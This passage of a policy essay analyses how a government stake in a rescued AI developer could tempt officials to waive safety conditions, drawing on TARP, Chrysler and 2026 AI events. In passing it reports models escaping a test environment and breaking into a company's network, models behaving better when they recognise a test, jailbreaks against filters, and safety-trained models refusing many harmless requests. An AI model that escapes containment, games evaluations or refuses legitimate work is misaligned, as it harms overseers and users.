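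They may still prefer the simpler figure. *The U.S. as Reluctant Shareholder* (Black, 2010) records that in June 2010 the Treasury announced as a "milestone" that TARP repayments, at $194 billion, had overtaken the $190 billion still outstanding. The Treasury also regularly called itself a "reluctant shareholder". A government keen to sell has less reason to grant a waiver, but if it sells quickly, any condition tied to its holding also ends sooner.

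The larger difficulty is that the other aims of a rescue can conflict with safety too. A government that wants to save jobs wants the company to grow, and a release limit holds back growth as well as the share price. But jobs may not be the main concern for an AI company. Goolsbee and Krueger opposed saving Chrysler on its own merits partly because many of its customers would have bought from Ford or General Motors instead, keeping much of the work in the country. Customers of a failed AI developer might switch just as easily, since 81% of the technology chiefs in Dataiku's poll expected to use at least two suppliers in 2026. A government would be more likely to justify the rescue by the need to keep advanced AI in national hands.

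That aim could weigh against safety conditions more heavily than repayment does. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported. The government had no Anthropic shares to protect and wanted fewer limits on its use of the models, and its actions threatened the company's sales.

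An official who values a national lead in AI has a further reason to grant a waiver, which can be added to the earlier rule:

stake × lost value + worth of a faster release to officials > weight on harm × expected harm

In the earlier example, officials with a 5% stake turned down a waiver worth $825 million because they gave full weight to the $5 billion of expected harm. If they also think a faster release is worth $4.5 billion to the country, the total benefit they count rises to $5.325 billion, which exceeds the harm, and they waive the condition. The shares account for less than a sixth of that benefit.

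National security threatens only some of the conditions. A government that wants to stay ahead of rivals has good reason to insist that the company guard its model weights, because stolen weights would help rivals catch up. It may also want the company to report serious incidents. It is more likely to relax release limits and restrictions on military use.

If a government kept a costly condition in force and then sold its shares at a loss, that would be good evidence that its other aims outweighed repayment and did not undermine safety. Waivers that officials justified by military need or competition with China would suggest that those other aims did undermine safety. Comparing rescued companies with similar ones in which the government owned nothing would help show whether repayment led to the waivers. If both received the same waivers, repayment would probably not be the cause, though the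 public would still have lost the protection.

### Blame for an accident

A particular official signs each waiver. If the model later causes a disaster, opponents can ask why that official let the company skip the test, and saving taxpayers money will be a weak defense. Officials who expect this may refuse a waiver even when it would bring in money. The government's stake adds to their political risk, because critics can accuse them of putting profit before public safety.

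Rescues also attract close attention. By Black's count, congressional committees and panels had held more than 100 hearings on the federal bailout by mid-2010. TARP's watchdogs also reported to Congress. Some recipients complained that they had to answer to several federal officials with conflicting demands. Having several overseers is an advantage for a safety condition, because the company and the official who manages the shares cannot easily settle everything between themselves.

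Politicians seem to see something to gain from acting on AI harms. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, members of the president's party, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But their coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The states also blame OpenAI for the harm, not the federal officials who left safety reviews voluntary. Those officials might find it harder to avoid blame after a rescue, because the government would own part of the company and would have signed its safety conditions.

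But blame requires a harm that people can see and trace. A family can connect a death to a conversation with a chatbot, and investigators linked an intrusion at one AI company in July to another company's AI agent. In other cases, it may be impossible to tell which model helped a criminal write malicious code, or whether another month of testing would have prevented it. Black mentions the public anger over bonuses at AIG, but those bonuses, unlike a missed test, had a known amount and known recipients.

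Officials can also reduce their risk of blame by leaving the condition in place and ignoring breaches. Suppose that skipping a test creates a 1% chance of a serious accident. If investigators would trace nine in ten such accidents to a signed waiver, the official who signs one runs a 0.9% risk of blame. If they would trace only one in ten to quiet non-enforcement, the risk falls to 0.1%. Enforcement carries a more immediate political risk, because if a delay sends the company back toward bankruptcy, everyone will know which department ordered it.

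Officials cannot be sure that non-enforcement will stay hidden. Employees may report it, and a lawsuit over an accident can force a company to hand over its internal messages. An inspector with the right to see test results could expose breaches before any accident. Without such an inspector, fear of blame may affect how officials relax a condition more than whether they relax it. Black found that the US government had no rule book for its conduct as a shareholder, which makes it harder to show that an official broke a rule.

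The hearings and watchdogs after 2008 are evidence of scrutiny, but they don't show that scrutiny kept any particular condition in force. Better evidence would be a case in which officials refused a profitable waiver and recorded the risk of an accident as their reason. Stricter enforcement after a well-publicized accident at another company would also point to fear of blame. If auditors instead found few signed waivers but many breaches that officials had known about, that would suggest fear of blame had mainly led officials to avoid leaving a record.

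## The case for separating ownership from safety decisions, or refusing the stake

A government that refuses to rescue an AI company has no public money to recover from it, so the conflict between repayment and safety never arises. If the government does rescue the company, it could try to limit the conflict by having safety waivers granted by people who are not responsible for recovering the money, or by writing the terms so that a waiver would earn the public very little.

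### Refusing the rescue

*Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, proposes that Congress announce in advance that AI companies that fail will get no federal bailout. The group believes a bailout has already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts as part of it direct federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats in November to reject public money for the industry "under any circumstance", which would rule out even a rescue with strict safety conditions.

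Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution against AI bailouts on October 28. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that it would leave insolvent AI companies to reorganize or liquidate under existing bankruptcy law. Before the November elections, Casar called for a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won the House, or sooner if an opportunity arose. Democrats won the House, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026).

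These opponents are mostly concerned with who bears the losses. West (2026), speaking for AI Now, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the public would "absorb all of the downside risks". The demands Luckey lists from the resolution include legal action against executives who broke the law, disclosure of AI debt, and protection for workers and retirement savings. None of them concerns testing or releasing models. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer writes that the 2008 rescue money came with "extremely favorable conditions" for the companies, and he argues that failing AI companies should go bankrupt rather than be rescued.

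Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies, but that any relief should bring "commensurate public benefits", such as public equity stakes. Such stakes would be fairer to taxpayers, but they would also create the conflict over safety conditions.

Two members of the Revolving Door Project reject the stake as well. In The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), they recall that Wall Street spent heavily against President Obama in 2012, after his administration helped stabilize the banks. The crypto industry did the same against Democrats in 2024, a year and a half after the Biden administration protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. If they are right, a rescued AI company might fund candidates who promise to end its safety conditions.

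David Sacks opposes a bailout for a different reason. While he was President Trump's AI adviser, he argued that if one company fails, others will take its place (Gill, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). If so, a rescue would do little for the public. After leaving that post, he also opposed government shares in AI companies, warning of "corporate-government fusion" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He fears that officials would use ownership to control what AI tells people, a different danger from lenient safety enforcement.

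If the government refuses the stake, it has no financial interest in the company, but it also has no rescue contract in which to write a safety condition. It would have to rely on its ordinary powers, which can be considerable, since the Commerce Department suspended access to Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic. The government would therefore give up only the conditions that a desperate company would sign and that Congress would not pass as law.

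A promise to refuse is also hard to keep. The House resolution is nonbinding, and a government that sees a recession coming may regret its promise, just as Kydland and Prescott's government ends up protecting houses on the flood plain. Scherer's best answer is that refusing an AI company would do less damage than refusing a bank. AI companies do not hold household deposits or lend to small businesses, and they employ few people. The Open Markets Institute puts OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,000 and calculates that Nvidia and Alphabet together have fewer employees than General Motors had in 2008. But Scherer accepts that losses could spread through private lenders, insurers and pension funds that have put money into data centers. A government might then rescue those institutions and still let the developer fail.

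### What a collapse would leave behind

A developer's models remain after it fails. The American Prospect article points out that the data centers and intellectual property would survive even if the current owners lost everything. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer said that valuable assets "can be sold off in bankruptcy". For a frontier developer, those assets would include the model weights. The buyer would owe the government nothing, and the engineers who knew the models' weaknesses could take jobs elsewhere.

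Bankruptcy has its own conflict between money and safety. The people running the process must raise as much as they reasonably can for creditors. If a careless buyer offers $12 billion for the weights and a careful one offers $10 billion, selling to the careful one will normally require justifying the lower price to a court. A company that reorganizes can also ask the court to release it from burdensome contracts, which might include an agreement to let outsiders test its models. In the meantime, someone has to keep paying the staff who guard the weights.

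The Open Markets Institute would also stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI or Anthropic in a fire sale, because it fears they would become even more dominant. This would protect competition but exclude some of the buyers best equipped to keep the weights secure.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are. Scherer regards them largely as unreliable chatbots with little strategic importance. If Scherer is right, it hardly matters who buys the weights, but a safety condition would also have achieved little. US officials evidently took the risk more seriously when they suspended Fable 5 the month after the institute published its report. If the models are dangerous, selling the weights to a careless buyer or carelessly waiving a safety condition could do great harm.

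Even so, a rescue may only postpone the collapse. Scherer notes that most of the big US airlines that took public money after September 11, 2001 went bankrupt or sold themselves to a rival within several years. AI chips wear out or become outdated quickly, so a rescued developer might soon need more money. It would renegotiate its safety conditions each time it asked for more.

The government could limit the damage without taking a stake. Congress could pass security rules that bind whoever holds the weights, including a buyer in bankruptcy. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud, which would put the computing capacity in public hands, but not the weights or the staff. Scherer favors "speed bankruptcy" for financial firms, in which creditors immediately replace the shareholders as owners. If Congress extended this to AI developers, the staff, weights and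 security systems could stay together under new private owners. The government could also lend a bankrupt developer enough to keep its security running while it looks for a buyer, on the condition that it protects the weights.

### Loans and shares without votes

A government could rescue a company with a loan instead of buying shares. Under the earlier waiver rule, officials compare the expected harm with the company's lost value multiplied by the government's stake. With a loan, they would instead multiply the lost value by the fraction that falls on the lender, which is zero as long as the company can repay in full.

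The protection fails when the company is weak. Suppose a safety condition lowers a company's value by $7 billion, and the government has either lent the company $40 billion or bought 40% of it. The company has no other debts.

| Company's value without the condition | Value with the condition | Loss on a 40% stake | Loss on a $40 billion loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | $103 billion | $2.8 billion | None |
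| $45 billion | $38 billion | $2.8 billion | $2 billion |
| $35 billion | $28 billion | $2.8 billion | $7 billion |

In the last row, the lender has more reason than the shareholder to waive the condition, because the lender bears the whole loss. A rescued company will probably start near the bottom of the table and move up if it recovers. A loan therefore protects safety conditions best in the later years, when a shareholder would be watching whether the share price reaches break-even.

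Lenders can also soften the terms of a rescue loan. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York first lent AIG $85 billion at 8.5 percentage points above a standard market rate (Davidoff 2011, *Uncomfortable Embrace*). The Federal Reserve later eased the terms as AIG's finances got worse.

Taking away the government's votes would leave its conflict of interest in place. A 40% stake would lose as much value from a delay with or without votes, so officials would be just as tempted to grant a waiver. They could still do so, because that power comes from the rescue contract. Senator Sanders argues that public ownership should come with influence, and Ma reports that his bill is meant to let the government block corporate decisions that could harm Americans. Shares without votes would give up that power to block decisions.

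Under TARP, the Treasury bought non-voting preferred shares in 707 banks. Preferred shares usually pay a set dividend, and the company can buy them back at a set price. The Treasury's shares were closer to a loan than to ordinary stock, and this limited the government's financial interest in the banks' share prices more than the lack of votes did. The Treasury still kept some of that interest through warrants. It auctioned its Bank of America warrants for $1.54 billion in March 2010, according to *Financial Assistance* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

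Voting shares were also a poor predictor of how closely officials involved themselves in a company. GAO found that the Treasury had little or no involvement in Citigroup, where it held voting shares, and was more involved in AIG, General Motors and Chrysler, where it was a lender as well as an investor. A lender that receives regular reports can notice a breach of safety conditions early, but it also has more opportunities to reach a private understanding with the company.

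### Moving the waiver decision

Another option is to give the shares to one body and the power to waive conditions to another. If the safety body gains nothing from the shares, the stake is zero when the waiver rule is applied to it. GAO recommended in 2010 that any government acquiring part of a company have a plan for conflicts between its new role as shareholder or creditor and its existing role as regulator.

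The AIG rescue tested half of this idea. The Federal Reserve put the government's controlling stake, nearly 80% of the votes, into a trust whose three trustees had full power to vote and sell the shares. Under the trust's terms, they were to run the company with a view to repaying the government and to avoid disrupting the financial markets. The Treasury had formally given up almost all control, but Davidoff recounts that the Treasury or the Federal Reserve repeatedly had AIG's directors and top executives replaced, and that the assistant secretary who ran the rescue program met regularly with AIG's executives.

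A separate safety body could face the same informal pressure. In the earlier example, waiving the condition is worth $6.6 billion to a government with a 40% stake, and keeping it prevents $5 billion of expected harm. If the safety body gives the harm full weight, it will refuse the waiver unless it also counts more than about three quarters of the Treasury's gain. If it counts only a quarter of the harm, counting a fifth of the Treasury's gain is enough for it to grant the waiver. Secure funding and fixed terms of office would help it resist the pressure.

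Placing safety decisions outside the finance ministry would also help separate them from ownership. Japan, for example, has an independent nuclear regulator even though the state controls the country's largest utility. The separation was much weaker in the US, where the official who ruled on executive pay at rescued companies worked inside the Treasury.

A contract could instead leave the decision with the officials who manage the shares but require them to publish their reasons for each waiver. They would then give more weight to harm, because a published reason makes them easier to blame after an accident. Requiring a legislative vote would go further by giving the decision to people who do not manage the shares. But legislators have their own interests in a rescued company, such as jobs in their districts. To assess outside influence on General Motors and Chrysler, GAO reviewed the letters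 and emails that members of Congress and other officials had sent to the companies.

Both requirements make formal waivers harder to grant, which makes it more tempting for officials to ignore a breach or call a new model an update. One remedy is for the outside testers to publish a notice whenever they finish testing a model, so that anyone could see if the company had released a model without a notice. The contract would also need a definition of "new model" that officials could not easily stretch.

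Legislative votes are slow, and safety tests can become outdated within months. Congress could reasonably let the safety body replace an old test with one at least as strict, and require a vote only for a weaker replacement.

### Writing off the cost at the start

The government can also plan for its safety conditions to cost money. In the earlier example of a $25 billion rescue for a 25% stake, keeping the condition led to a loss of about $1.6 billion, and officials might waive the condition to avoid that loss. If the government had instead recorded $1.6 billion as safety spending when it signed the contract, and only the remaining $23.4 billion as an investment, it could keep the condition and break even on that investment.

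The write-off doesn't change any term in the waiver rule. The waiver would still bring in about $4.1 billion, so officials who cared little about the harm would still grant it. The write-off does remove the extra temptation to avoid reporting a loss, which matters in close cases. It works only if the forecast is roughly right. If the condition costs twice as much as expected, officials will still have a loss to explain.

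The government could get a similar result by demanding more shares for the same $25 billion. It would need about 26.7% of the company to break even with the condition in force. But the larger stake would increase the value to the government of waiving the condition from about $4.1 billion to about $4.4 billion. Recording the cost as spending avoids this problem.

Officials may not stick to the adjusted break-even price. The law that created TARP required the government to record the program's estimated cost to taxpayers up front, adjusted for risk, but the Treasury celebrated in June 2010 when cash repayments overtook the amount still outstanding. A minister who wants to announce a larger profit could use the same cash comparison for an AI rescue, so the contract should state the adjusted price and the legislature should use it when it reviews the investment.

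### One rule for every developer

A safety rule that also applies to a rescued company's rivals reduces the lost value in the waiver formula, because customers have less reason to switch. In the earlier example, nine tenths of the $16.5 billion loss went to competitors. If the same rule applied to all of them, the government's 40% share of the loss would fall to $660 million. Officials would then keep the condition even if they counted the harm at only 14% of its value.

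The closest thing the United States has to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If one of these companies needed a rescue, the government could make that company's commitments contractually binding without putting it far behind the other five, as long as they kept their own commitments.

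The Accord would help less with the costliest conditions. It commits companies to pay for safety teams and auditors, but it doesn't require them to delay a model that fails a test. Rivals outside the Accord, including Chinese developers, could still win customers. If a release rule covered the companies that would otherwise pick up two thirds of the lost business, the rescued company would lose $6.6 billion, and the government's share of that loss would be about $2.6 billion. Officials would then keep the condition only if they counted the harm at more than about half its value.

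A common rule can also fail if the government exempts only the company it partly owns. While every other developer waits for a test, that company can take their customers, so the exemption could be worth at least as much as a waiver was before the rule. The rule protects safety conditions only if a waiver for one developer applies to all or, failing that, if rivals have a right to challenge the exemption in court. Rivals would have the money and motive to sue, whereas a contract between the government and one company leaves almost nobody in a position to object.

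### Fiat's reward for a 40-mile-per-gallon car

A rescue can reward compliance instead of punishing a breach. When the US government rescued Chrysler in 2009, the Italian carmaker Fiat received 20% of the reorganized company in return for technology and management, without paying cash. It could earn another 5 percentage points for each of three goals it met. Fiat met the first in January 2011, by getting an engine of its own design ready for production in the United States, and the second that April, by expanding Chrysler's sales outside North America. The third required a car built in the United States, on Fiat's technology, that got at least 40 miles per gallon. Fiat met it in January 2012 with the Dodge Dart, about six months after the Treasury had sold its last Chrysler shares.

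The extra shares came from Chrysler's other owners, including the Treasury, whose stake fell from about 9.9% to 9.2% after the first goal and to 8.6% after the second. Shareholders are usually tempted to be lenient about conditions, but here officials would have given away public shares for nothing if they had declared an unmet goal met. They also had no reason to waive a goal, because Fiat simply didn't receive the extra shares if it missed one.

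An AI rescue could copy this for a modest safety measure. If four extra weeks of testing lowered a $100 billion company's value by $800 million, private investors who own 60% of it would lose $480 million. Giving them half a percent of the company from the government's stake, worth about $500 million, would be just enough to cover their loss. For the condition that costs $16.5 billion, they would lose $9.9 billion, and the government would have to give them more than 10% of the company. Rewards therefore suit cheap measures better than expensive ones. They also leave the company free to decline, which is acceptable for extra research but not for a test meant to keep a dangerous model off the market.

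The 40-mile-per-gallon goal was easy to judge because the United States had a standard laboratory test for fuel economy. The choice of measure still mattered, because the goal used the raw laboratory result, which is higher than the adjusted figure on a new car's window sticker. Better fuel economy also helped sell the car, so Fiat had a commercial reason to pursue it even without the goal.

Some safety goals for AI could be nearly as clear. An auditor can check whether outside testers had four weeks with a model, whether the company reported incidents within three days, or whether hired attackers failed to copy the model weights. These goals mostly measure effort or security, so a company could meet them all and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

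A goal for the model's own behavior would be closer to what the public cares about, but a model may recognize a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use. Similarly, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. This worked because a car pollutes on every trip. But a catastrophic failure of an AI model might happen once in many millions of uses, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the company had earned its reward.

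## How much safety conditions cost an AI developer

A government's temptation to waive a safety condition depends on how much the condition costs the company. In the earlier example of a $110 billion company, the limit on that cost was about 11% of the company's value for a government with a 40% stake. Researchers have measured how much safety measures lower test scores and how much extra computing power they use, and these effects have shrunk quickly and are now mostly small. The effect of delay is harder to measure, and delay hurts a company most when it is short of cash.

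### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the alignment tax, or safety tax, as the cost of insisting on AI systems that actually try to do what people want. He included it in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a diagram of the field's problems, and explained it in a talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). The EA Forum, a discussion site, credits him with two ways of dealing with the tax. People can find ways to pay it, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or look for techniques that reduce it. A safety condition in a rescue contract requires the rescued developer to pay the tax.

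Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is how much worse alignment makes the model at some task. The development tax is the money and effort spent aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a newly trained model safe enough to release.

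Leike roughly estimated that producing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, probably cost OpenAI 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect such savings to continue indefinitely, because more capable models will eventually need new techniques.

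Leike suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model must write two answers and submit the better one to match the unsafe model, the tax is 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, because business customers can switch models easily. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with more restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, though Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways.

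The alignment tax can also be negative. People who compared answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of an original GPT-3 model with 175 billion. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* treats zero as the best possible tax, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes this. The InstructGPT result is good evidence that alignment can make a product more useful. It is weaker evidence about safety conditions, because the comparison left out content restrictions, which customers may like much less.

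### Reasoning lost to safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ability a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained three open reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two versions of the training data: SafeChain, which had a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and DirectRefusal, which had only a short stock thought and a flat refusal. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

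| Model | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% correct, 60.4% harmful | 51.5% correct, 30.8% harmful | 35.4% correct, 0.8% harmful |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% correct, 50.7% harmful | 54.6% correct, 42.1% harmful | 40.4% correct, 6.3% harmful |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% correct, 29.5% harmful | 41.4% correct, 30.5% harmful | 34.9% correct, 1.2% harmful |

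Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the models' GPQA scores by about 15 to 23 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only one point and made it modestly safer, but LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer. The training took less than 15 minutes on eight chips for s1.1-32B, so the burden was almost entirely lost ability.

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did so little damage to DeepSeek32B because its examples came from a related model. A later paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), supports this. Its method rewrites the safety examples to resemble what the model would have written itself. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and by 21.2% with another dataset, without making the models less safe.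 *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had found that earlier fixes still left a slight loss.

By late 2026 the loss of ability from safety training had almost disappeared in some experiments. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety examples together with mathematics and coding problems. At each step they compared the change that would improve safety with the change that would improve reasoning, and when the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that would have damaged reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model's average on the same ability tests rose slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8.

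But the 7-billion-parameter model also began to refuse harmless requests. On test questions that only sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22.3% but also slightly lowered the safety scores. The good ability scores appear to come from the version that refused almost half of these questions, since its safety results are identical. A test of mathematics and coding would therefore show almost no safety tax, even though some customers would find the model very frustrating.

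These models are small by frontier standards, and the large developers publish less about their own training. The trend is still encouraging for a government that wants to keep its conditions. The performance loss fell from 23 points to less than one in under two years, so it is unlikely to be the reason a rescue contract fails.

### Filters and the customers they turn away

Developers also place filters around a finished model to block dangerous questions and answers. In 2025, Anthropic tested one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The filters cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the system's successor, reports that the original needed about 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic,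 which made it hard to use widely.

The successor first runs a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing power, and passes only suspicious conversations to a more powerful filter. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the computing power needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that refusals on real traffic fell to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, and that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of testing got full answers to all eight of the testers' forbidden questions. For a company that spends $5 billion a quarter running its models, the old filters would have cost $1.15 billion and the new ones $50 million.

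Price competition costs a developer far more than the new filters do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to discounts and lower prices on new models. That was about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue.

An average refusal rate doesn't distinguish refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared three Claude models on biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins but also 37.6% of the harmless sequences, which would make it nearly useless to many biologists. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many of the toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Much of Sonnet 5's lost usefulness therefore came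 from imprecision rather than strictness. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences.

Safeguards can also send customers who need help with security work to foreign competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. Five senators wrote in a letter that the victim had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models kept refusing to help (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

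In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the model's safeguards too broad, and said that keeping customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse "carries real costs for us with customers". Such losses would affect a company recovering from a rescue more if it depended on a few large customers in biology or security.

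### What a week of delay loses

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. A one-week delay to its next model would cost much less than that, because the company would keep selling its existing models. It would lose only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in that week, plus the revenue from any customers who left instead of waiting.

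lost revenue = (weeks of delay × extra weekly revenue from the new model) + (weekly revenue from customers who leave × weeks they stay away)

Suppose a new model would raise weekly revenue by 10%, or $130 million. A six-week delay then costs $780 million in sales. If customers who account for 1% of revenue also leave for a year, the company loses another $676 million. The total is about $1.5 billion, compared with $7.8 billion for six full weeks of revenue. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, because the company doesn't have to pay to run the new model during the delay.

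Lost customers matter more as the delay grows. A business that has rewritten its software for a rival's model has little reason to switch back when the delayed model is released. The loss also repeats if every later model is six weeks late.

Suspending a model after release takes it away from customers who already use it and can immediately break any products they have built on it. A condition that lets the government withdraw a released model could therefore cost the developer more per week than a test before release.

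### The suspensions and delays of June 2026

The Commerce Department issued its order on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and after the government had discovered a jailbreak. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). According to Tom's Hardware, these were the first US export controls on an AI model instead of hardware.

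The 18-day suspension fell entirely within the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue still grew about 144%, to $11.6 billion. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter from Weiss Ratings, put annualized revenue above $65 billion in July, compared with a second-quarter pace of about $46 billion. Other growth made up for any sales Anthropic lost to the suspension.

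Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue rose by about $5.4 billion, compared with about $6.8 billion the quarter before. Price cuts contributed to the slowdown, and wary customers may have too, but Nolan's account of the results does not link it to the suspension. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the prospectus on possible "significant reputational harm" from such orders but gives no figure for lost sales.

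In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to isolate the order's effect by comparing its forecasts from before the order with new ones made while the models were still down. Its central forecast of annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The pessimistic end of its range for Anthropic's market value after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the department lifted the order. FutureSearch expected investors to keep allowing for the risk of another shutdown, because they had learned that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

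These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that a suspension raises a company's risk more than it lowers its expected sales. An order that lasted less than three weeks reduced the pessimistic valuation by enough that a government with a 40% stake would have lost about $49 billion on paper.

Anthropic could also survive this suspension easily. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including those behind Claude Code, its fast-growing programming tool. Customers who switched to Opus paid $25 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) instead of $50, so Anthropic kept about half the revenue from them if their usage stayed the same. A rescued company with only one good model would have no good substitute to sell.

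OpenAI's delay was milder. It limited access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after talks with the administration, and customers could keep using its older models. Neither the senators nor Tom's Hardware estimated how much the delay cost OpenAI in sales.

The senators were more worried about what customers would do later. They argued that companies and governments may build on Chinese models as a precaution if they cannot predict whether an American model will stay available. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, but the rise reflects what investors expected, and other news may have contributed to it. During the suspension, Fortune (2026) had also raised the possibility that customers would turn to Chinese models and that OpenAI would hesitate to release its next model. Neither source names a customer that left Anthropic because of the suspension.

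Much of the cost came from how the government acted. The order took effect immediately, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. With a month's notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check and kept most of its customers. A rescue contract could give the government the same power at a lower cost to the company by stating in advance who may stop a release, on what evidence and for how long.

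### Anthropic's six weeks and a three-month lead

The training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 comes earlier in the process. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, until at least January, but continued smaller-scale research. Amodei also paused general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve, and said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

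It is too early to see lost customers. The training delay will not affect sales until the next model would have gone on sale, and Anthropic may make up some of the time before then. Meanwhile it can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments. The spare capacity is useful because Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. The release pause could affect sales sooner, because it holds back models that are closer to being finished.

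Competition limits how long a developer can afford to delay a model's release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models. If a developer can charge extra for a new model only until an open-weight one matches it, releasing on schedule gives it about 13 weeks of higher prices. A six-week delay would leave seven weeks and eliminate nearly half of the extra revenue.

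That is probably too pessimistic. Many customers pay for support and reliability as well as test scores, and don't switch as soon as a free model catches up. Some open-weight developers are also suspected of training on the answers of American models, in which case a delay would slow them down too. But closed rivals may be only weeks behind, and they can take business during a delay much faster than a free model would. A rule that binds every closed developer would remove the risk of losing business to closed rivals, but not the risk of losing it to open-weight models.

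### When a subsidy goes to one competitor

A rescue changes the rivals' behavior as well as the rescued company's. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of developers racing to produce a powerful AI system. Each one buys computing power at a set price and divides it between performance and safety:

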